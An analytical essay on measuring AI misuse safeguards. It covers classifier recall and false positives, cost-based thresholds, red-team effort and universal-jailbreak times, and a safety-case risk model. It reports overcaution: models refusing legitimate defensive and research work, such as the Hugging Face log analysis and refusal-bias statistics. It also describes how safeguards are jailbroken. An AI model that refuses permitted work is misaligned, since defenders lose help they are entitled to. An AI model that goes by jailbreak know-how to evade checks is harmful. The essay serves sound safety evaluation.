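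Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement from September 2026, reports a larger change. The new model may search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also describes this drop as 60% fewer false positives and attributes part of it to allowing the search for flaws. That part reflects a change in the rules, because blocks that were once intentional now count as false positives.

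Anthropic followed the same process for biology, but started from a stricter point. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Users' questions about lab results or homework topics could be passed to a less capable model.

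Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. This led to the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks in August, mentioned earlier. Anthropic says the classifier also got better at telling subtly different questions apart, but we can't tell from the 85% figure how much of the cut came from that improvement and how much from the new rules.

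R&D World noted that the 85% figure is a relative reduction, and that Anthropic had published neither an absolute false positive rate nor the make-up of the test set. It is also not entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August post applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, while the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two would be nearly the same only if almost all the earlier fallbacks had been harmless.

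Anthropic published much less about misses. In its August post, the company says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. If the old classifier had produced 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for truly dangerous requests, the new one would produce 150. The reduction in fallbacks would be 85% whether those 150 included all ten dangerous requests or only five.

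In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes of ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That is a recall of 99.3%, though with only three misses, the true miss rate could by chance be as high as about 2%. The tasks were openly about exploits, so the result doesn't measure how well the safeguards catch people who disguise what they are doing.

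Recall also depends on whether it is calculated per episode or per turn. The safeguards flagged an episode after 27 turns on average, so recall per turn could be far below 99%. The delay did little harm if the early turns were only preparation, but if they had already produced something an attacker could use, the episode was partly a miss even though it counts as a catch.

### How far written rules can settle the matter

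A defender of precision and recall can reply that labels need not be perfect. A developer can write narrow rules, train people to apply them and measure how often those people agree. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse but to "really narrowly target the most pernicious". The constitution behind its classifiers is an example of such rules, and Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the scope narrow supports this approach.

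The reply works best when the answer itself is dangerous and hardly anyone needs it for legitimate work. Examples are working ransomware and detailed instructions for making a known nerve agent. Two people applying the same written rule would probably agree on most such cases. The asker's intentions matter little, because an honest person could still lose the answer or pass it on. Recall therefore has a clear meaning for these harms, even if attackers later make the figure out of date.

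In biology, a rule against producing dangerous substances would catch some important medical work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Adding an exception for medicine would encourage people to claim a medical purpose.

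Written rules help least with scams, searches for software flaws and projects assembled from ordinary questions. Rules can make labels consistent in these cases, but consistent labels may still be a poor measure of harm. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, exclude fraud that involves no malware or other cyber element. A request for a fraudulent investment pitch therefore counts as a negative, and letting it through doesn't lower the classifiers' recall, whether or not another safeguard stops it.

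A narrow rule also limits what a developer can claim. If the rule covers 60% of the harm that people could do with a model, and the classifier catches 95% of that portion and nothing else, it stops 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of the total. The 95% recall is accurate for requests the rule covers. Working out the share of total harm stopped also requires an estimate of how much harm the rule leaves out, which tests on requests the rule covers can't provide.

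### Supplying the missing context

When the right label depends on who is asking, a developer can try to find out who that is. Anthropic offers vetted users its Mythos models, which are the same underlying models as Fable with fewer restrictions. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes two routes to access, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the cybersecurity programme reduces safeguards for work on systems a team is authorised to protect.

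OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their biosafety and security controls, among other things. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can get in the way of useful research.

Verifying users can help a developer separate requests that look identical. Suppose 1,000 requests to write exploits arrive each week, all in the same words, 980 from professional testers and 20 from criminals. A filter that reads only the text can refuse them all, allow them all, or choose among them at random. Now suppose a verification programme has admitted the users who sent 900 of the professional requests and one of the criminal ones. If the developer helps only those users, it refuses 19 of the 20 criminal requests and only 80 of the 980 legitimate ones.

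Vetting is itself a screening test, and some people will try to beat it. A criminal may set up a plausible company, steal a verified user's password or already work for an approved institution. Anthropic said in 2025 that, before exempting users from its weapons classifiers, it manually checked that their organisations were legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. It also paid outside firms to look for leaked credentials. Honest independent researchers and small laboratories may find such checks harder to pass.

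A verified identity also makes it easier to follow one user's requests over time, which account-level detection requires. But it can't show what someone will later do with an answer, and it doesn't help with kinds of harm the developer hasn't thought of.

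## What errors cost, from a lost email to a catastrophe

Two developers can agree on which requests are harmful and still want different thresholds, because they disagree about how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to flag a harmless one. Multiplying the number of misses by an average loss estimates total harm well for spam and fairly well for card fraud, but poorly when one miss in thousands could do more damage than all the others combined.

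### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that one in ten requests with a score of 0.1 really is harmful. Let p be a request's score, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Allowing it costs p × C_FN on average. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The classifier should therefore flag a request when:

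p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as seeing a spam message, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter used the same penalty but had a threshold of about 0.85, because each correct decision was also worth 1. For each kind of error, the formula uses the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one.

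Suppose that refusing a genuine card purchase costs a bank £5 in lost fees and goodwill. With an average UK fraud loss of £158 per case, the bank should refuse a payment if the chance of fraud is above 5/163, or about 3%. The bank also knows the size of each payment, so it can do better by setting a threshold for each one. It should refuse a £20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 20%, and a £2,000 payment if it is above 0.25%.

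A shop that bears its own fraud losses can use a simpler rule. If its profit margin is m, a genuine sale at price P earns m × P, and a fraudulent one loses goods that cost (1 − m) × P. The formula then gives a threshold of m. A software company with a 90% margin should accept any order that is less than 90% likely to be fraudulent, while a console shop with a 5% margin should refuse an order once that likelihood reaches 5%. Fees for disputed payments would lower both thresholds. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie reports that sellers of games and software do tolerate a lot of fraud, while sellers of expensive hardware may hold a first order until they have spoken to the customer.

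### A threshold of one in a million

Suppose answering a dangerous request does a million times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The classifier should then block any request whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million.

No practical test set can confirm that a classifier's scores are right at probabilities as low as one in a million. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million allowed requests are dangerous, reviewers would have to read 3 million of them and find every one harmless, by the rule of three. At a minute each, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. If the reviewers mislabelled even one request in 10,000, they would make 300 mistakes while looking for about three dangerous requests.

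In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. At 95% recall, five harmful exchanges remain among the nearly 10 million that the classifier allows, or one in two million. That is below the threshold, so the developer should allow them. If recall in use is only 70%, 30 harmful exchanges remain, or about one in 333,000, and the developer should also block everything the classifier allowed. The developer should switch from allowing almost all traffic to allowing none when recall falls below about 90%, but developers can't measure recall against adapting users precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that level.

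It is also uncertain how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If it is 100,000 times as bad, rather than a million times, the threshold is ten times higher. The formula still shows that a developer should block more when misses are worse, but it can't determine the exact threshold. Anthropic's safety margin also favors blocking more, without specifying a number.

### How recall hides severity

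Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts. Of these, 999 would each do one unit of harm, and one would do 10,000. A classifier that catches the 999 and misses the other has a recall of 99.9%, but it prevents only 9% of the harm (999 of 10,999 units). A classifier that catches only the worst attempt has a recall of 0.1% and prevents 91% of the harm.

Severity-weighted recall measures this directly:

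severity-weighted recall = harm that the caught cases would have done / harm that all the cases would have done

Recall and severity-weighted recall are equal, on average, if the classifier is as likely to catch the worst cases as the rest. That is doubtful when the people behind the worst cases are the most careful. If the classifier catches 99.9% of ordinary attempts and has a 50% chance of catching the worst one, its expected recall is 99.85%, but its expected severity-weighted recall is about 55%.

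Banks can calculate something close to this because they know how much money each fraud would have taken, but an AI developer has to guess how much damage an answer would have done. Even if every guess were right, the classifier would score 9% on these 1,000 attempts if it missed only the worst one and 100% if it missed none, so the score would depend on a single result. A more useful test would include at least a hundred very severe cases and report recall on them separately.

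The damage from one miss can also depend on other misses. If someone needs eight answers to build a weapon and can't get them elsewhere, all the harm may come from the eighth miss. Once those answers are public, another leak adds little harm. Multiplying the number of misses by an average loss doesn't give the total damage in either case.

### Why the best level of card fraud is above zero

McKenzie estimates that criminals who pay with stolen card details cost the world between $10 billion and $20 billion a year. Banks, shops and governments could reduce these losses much further, but McKenzie argues that they are right not to, because the controls would also stop honest people from buying things. For example, a shop that required every customer to buy in person would stop most international fraud gangs, but it would also lose every honest customer who lives too far away.

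Suppose fraud costs a shop $20,000 a year. Each check the shop adds halves the remaining fraud but drives away honest customers who would have brought in $3,000 of profit. The first check saves $10,000 and the second saves $5,000, so both are worthwhile. A third would save only $2,500, less than the $3,000 in lost profit, so the shop should stop at two checks and accept $5,000 of fraud a year.

The argument relies on several premises, and some of them fail for a misuse that could kill thousands of people.

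| Premise | Card fraud | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Controls also burden honest people | Yes | Yes |
| Each further reduction in harm costs more | Usually | Probably |
| Each loss is bounded | Yes, by the price of the goods | No useful limit |
| Someone can absorb the loss or insure against it | Yes, usually the shop | Not fully |
| The loss is reversible | Mostly, with a refund or new stock | No |
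| Whoever sets the controls bears the loss | Mostly | No, mostly the public does |
| Losses are frequent enough to learn from | Yes | No |

In the United States, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of a fraudulent payment, and banks almost always waive it. The loss passes to the bank, then to the company that processes the shop's payments, and finally to the shop, which treats it as an ordinary business expense. No such chain could absorb the cost of a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) warns that if a language model helped someone cause one, its developer could face damages greater than the value of any company. Everyone else would bear the excess, so a developer that weighed only its own losses would spend too little on prevention. McKenzie sees a smaller version of this problem in identity theft, where companies can take risks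 whose losses fall on other people, and thinks regulation can help there.

The first two premises still hold, so the best level of risk is above zero for any model that a company releases. But accepting that risk is different from accepting fraud, because the shop expects to lose about $5,000 every year and can add a check if it loses more. A developer accepts a small chance of a disaster that may never have happened before, and has no yearly total of losses to show whether it chose well. For cheap scams and spam written with a language model, most of the premises hold, and the argument for tolerating some misuse applies much as it does to card fraud.

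### Blocked defenders and researchers

False positives can also do harm. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that students had sent to language models while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make a system harder to attack, 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, and zero for requests to read logs.

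The three models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, and 11.6% from students who didn't. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to be suspicious of such claims, since attackers make them too and a model can't check them. The models all date from 2024, and the refusals came from their own training rather than from separate classifiers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current safeguards.

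In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its staff wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, and the attackers as OpenAI's own models. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so the Fable refusals were false positives by its own definition.

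Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The refusals delayed a company that had enough hardware, but a hospital or a small business under attack might have had no substitute ready. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".

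Very costly false positives affect the threshold just as very costly misses do. If most wrongly blocked requests cost one unit but one in a million costs a million units, perhaps because a defender fails to stop a major attack, the average cost of a false positive doubles. The best threshold then roughly doubles too. As an example of the benefits at stake, Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a less restricted model, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox.

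### The reaction to Fable 5

Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure was an average over all users, and some groups triggered them far more often. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that the model refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, as TechCrunch reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

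Benchmark results show how concentrated the blocks were. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable's safeguards had blocked, and then with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures hardly changed the model's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, evaluators reported refusals about 35% of the time.

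A buyer comparing models therefore needs to know how the tester counted the blocks. A score without the safeguards describes a model the public can't use, but including them means the score can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

Some users may leave for models with weaker safeguards, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible biology and cybersecurity filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He distrusted the model and argued for open alternatives because of its hidden limits on AI research. These cases don't show how many people left. If many did, Anthropic would no longer see their requests, including any harmful ones.

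Anthropic made each false positive less harmful by sending most flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. In the cost rule, a tenfold cut in C_FP lowers the best threshold almost tenfold when misses are much more harmful than false positives, so a developer with a good fallback can justify flagging more. Blocking nearly all biology left biologists no worse off than delaying Fable 5, which Anthropic says was the alternative, and everyone else got the model sooner. But biologists were much worse off than they would have been with a precise classifier.

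Anthropic's August and September changes reduced false positives within three months of launch but did not eliminate them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than the company's Opus 5 model. After the August change, Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Who would cause the worst cases

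Even when a catastrophe is possible, blocking broadly is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the false positives cause. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. A broad block that removed a tenth of the added risk would save about 120 lives a year on average, so it would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer deaths than that by slowing medical research.

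This case for broad blocking assumes that the people who would cause the worst harm can disguise a request well enough to pass a narrow filter, but can't jailbreak a broad one or get equivalent help elsewhere. Anthropic said it widened its biology safeguards partly out of concern about "well-resourced malicious actors." Such groups might fit the assumption if, as the company believes, Fable 5 offers them something no other source does. But they are also the most able to pay for a jailbreak or hire their own experts.

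Others argue that a filter is worth having even if it stops only unskilled attackers. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people and ten skilled people want to cause a disaster, and unrestricted access to a model would raise each unskilled person's chance of success by one in 10,000. The filter stops 95% of the unskilled group and none of the skilled group.

| Added chance for each skilled person | Added disasters, unskilled | Added disasters, skilled | Share the filter prevents |
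|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

In every row, the filter prevents an expected 0.095 disasters, and whether it is worth using depends on that reduction. To judge whether the model is safe to release with the filter, we need the number of disasters still expected, which ranges from 0.005 to just over one.

There is some evidence that models help people with limited skills the most. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can bring people with little biology training up to or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Anthropic judged in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

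Laboratory work may be a harder obstacle than computer-based tasks. The group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improves laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They expected that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

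The argument for a filter that stops only unskilled people also depends on them staying unable to bypass it. If a skilled person publishes a universal jailbreak, the 1,000 unskilled people in the example can use it too, and the filter prevents almost nothing until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

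## Measuring effort and severity instead of a miss rate

One published jailbreak can undo a filter, so a developer may learn more from how long a jailbreak takes to find, and what it allows, than from the share of saved prompts its classifier catches. Researchers have built measures of both effort, which is the time or money needed to get past a safeguard, and severity, which is how much more damage someone can do once past it. These measures suit attackers who adapt, because the testers adapt too. But they still depend on judgements about which requests are harmful and who should do the testing, and neither counts the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

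### A five-step evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process for developers. The institute is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. Its process has five steps:

1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some prevent harmful answers, some keep dangerous people off the service, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
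3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements, and let outsiders review the reasoning.

Recall on a fixed dataset can be part of the evidence, but the process doesn't specify how high recall must be or how many hours of failed red-teaming would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one possible answer, which the institute developed with outside researchers.

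### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't cause serious harm, while a control case is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low even though it could.

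*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a control case for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means more than two weeks' work towards causing large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the answers in any way and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.

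Constant bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer tests bans separately. It tells red-teamers when it would have closed their account and adds a time penalty to their score. A different team works out the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. Clymer and colleagues also want red-teamers to be more skilled than novices, to earn large sums for success, and to own no shares in the developer.

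The next step converts these hours into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long novices persist. Then:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the AI model, for the model without safeguards, and for the model with them. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the model uses the wrong success curve, apparently by mistake.) The red-team results supply the curve for the guarded model. If a novice can use Q answers a day, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade safeguards for r requests, then:

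p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who gets r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but getting them takes longer with safeguards, and some novices will give up first.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and evading the safeguards doubles the time every step takes. A novice then needs 60 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 30. The percentages in this invented example are each novice's chance of succeeding before they give up.

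| Novices give up after | Attempts | No AI model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 120 days | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The unguarded model adds 1.45 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.25, so the safeguards remove 83% of the added risk. The ten most persistent people account for 29% of expected successes with the unguarded model and 40% with the guarded one.

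### Where the inputs come from

An AI model's uplift is how much more harm a person could do with the unguarded model than with no AI model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety, and want researchers to measure it by studying people rather than only testing models.

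The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives one such measurement. Non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Experts would still have to guess how much a feasible plan raises the chance of a disaster.

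They would also have to guess how long would-be attackers persist, and the result is sensitive to that guess. In the invented example, if 30 of the 60 people who give up after 30 days continued to 60 days instead, the risk added by the guarded model would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 expected successes, even with the same red-team results.

The formula also has much the same structure as the earlier one for expected harm, N × b × (1 − r) × L. The number of attempts replaces N × b, the number of harmful cases, and the average damage D replaces L. The only real change is that a chance of success that depends on persistence replaces the miss rate, 1 − r. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the request set represents what novices would ask. So their method still relies on versions of the fixed-population, separate-errors and transfer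 premises, and on an agreed list of harmful requests.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the AI model affects risk only by saving time, and that novices would ask a guarded model for the same things in the same order. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one to overstate the risk. They add that too much caution would produce false warnings and burden companies needlessly. A developer deciding whether to release a model would then face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

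### A three-month warning

A risk estimate made before release can become outdated when somebody finds a better jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. It keeps a red team working after release, which may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If an evaluation predicts that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

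Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example run, the risk had levelled off before the jailbreak appeared. It then climbed, crossed the threshold three months later, and levelled off at a higher value. A developer who responded within a month would have kept the risk below the threshold.

The delay arises because a novice who can suddenly get every answer still has weeks or months of work to do. In the invented example, expected successes would rise gradually from 0.5 a year towards 1.7. But the developer has to both notice and fix the jailbreak within the month. If the developer first heard of it after ten weeks, only about three weeks would remain.

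The three-month figure is an illustration, since Clymer and colleagues chose example settings for what they call a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious damage or the damage follows within days. A cyberattack could meet both conditions.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's trends report compares the effort needed to get past the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and a new technique. In every system the institute has tested, its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

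The UK government called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but the figure compares one team's times on two systems, which the institute doesn't name. If an attacker is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, a single success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to about 280 hours for the average time. By the same reasoning, the true ratio between the two systems could be anything from just above 1 to more than 1,600. The institute's account of what happened is better evidence than the ratio, because having to invent a new technique is harder than reusing a public one.

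The figures also vary widely among current systems. Davies, who works at the institute, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said one developer's model might take 30 minutes to break and another's five hours. A single model took about five hours to break for biology requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards. In data from a public red-teaming competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

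OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute had developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

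Tests of GPT-5.6 a few months later had a similar outcome. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

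| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed systems | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before launch | Cybersecurity | Hours, for some jailbreaks |

The last two rows show that a few hours of expert work could still defeat the cybersecurity safeguards of a leading model in 2026. They don't show that progress has stopped, because biology has generally had stronger safeguards than cybersecurity.

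### Why universal jailbreaks matter more than single misses

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would increase "exponentially".

That depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one failure ends the project, the chance of completing it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and each further step lowers that chance by a tenth. If the attacker can retry a failed step, the project takes about 56 tries on average, and the number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of steps. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when a failure brings a ban or spoils the work already done.

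OpenAI still uses recall alongside these measures. It had red-teamers work on tasks that stand in for developing new biological threats, and reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. This test is harder than one on ordinary saved prompts, because the red-teamers were trying to succeed. Engineers can use a figure like this to decide which prompts to train on next, but it does not show whether the prompts that got through were enough to complete a task.

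### Whose hours, and with what tools

How long an attack takes depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguard. For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and its internal policy guidance. The team could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI turned off some protections so the team could test others. A criminal would have none of this, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. A very large criminal group might still succeed sooner than one small team.

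Two groups can reach quite different conclusions about how hard the same model is to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, below an estimated cost of $14,000. Yet the institute's experts had broken pre-launch versions within hours. Ten hours of expert time at $200 an hour would cost $2,000, about a seventh of FAR.AI's figure. Fixes OpenAI made before release may explain part of the gap. FAR.AI's attacks also did not adjust to the model's answers, and an hourly wage leaves out the years it takes to become an expert.

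AI can also do part of the attacker's work. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Counting only human hours leaves out this effort. If an AI agent took over all but 30 minutes of a seven-hour search, the human time would fall by 93% even though the safeguard had not changed. Measuring effort in money is better because it can include both wages and computing, but an estimate will go out of date as AI models become cheaper and more skilled.

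Comparing times can also understate how much a safeguard has improved. Davies says the institute's own attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved, so six hours in 2026 may reflect a stronger safeguard than six hours would have two years earlier. To separate the effect of better attacks from that of better safeguards, testers could give a new team the old tools, or try current tools on an old system.

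Effort figures also leave out false positives. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, but it would also be useless. For example, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filter, so some of its resistance probably came from blocking biologists' legitimate requests. A fair comparison would include the false positive rate at which each attack time was measured, as it would for recall.

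### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen when nobody has agreed on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. US export controls of 12 June covered both models and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

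In the Amazon report that prompted the order, researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. They cover only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they can't rule out that someone could have taken the technique further.

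The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Recall on the reported technique had risen to over 99%, but the fix may have prevented almost no harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the fix hindered attackers very little and gave programmers more false alarms.

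### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that governments and developers needed a common way to decide which jailbreaks call for urgent action. In July, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
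| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Significantly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

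The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new does no harm however easy it is to use, but addition would still give it points for ease. The scale therefore has a rule that a capability gain of zero makes the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

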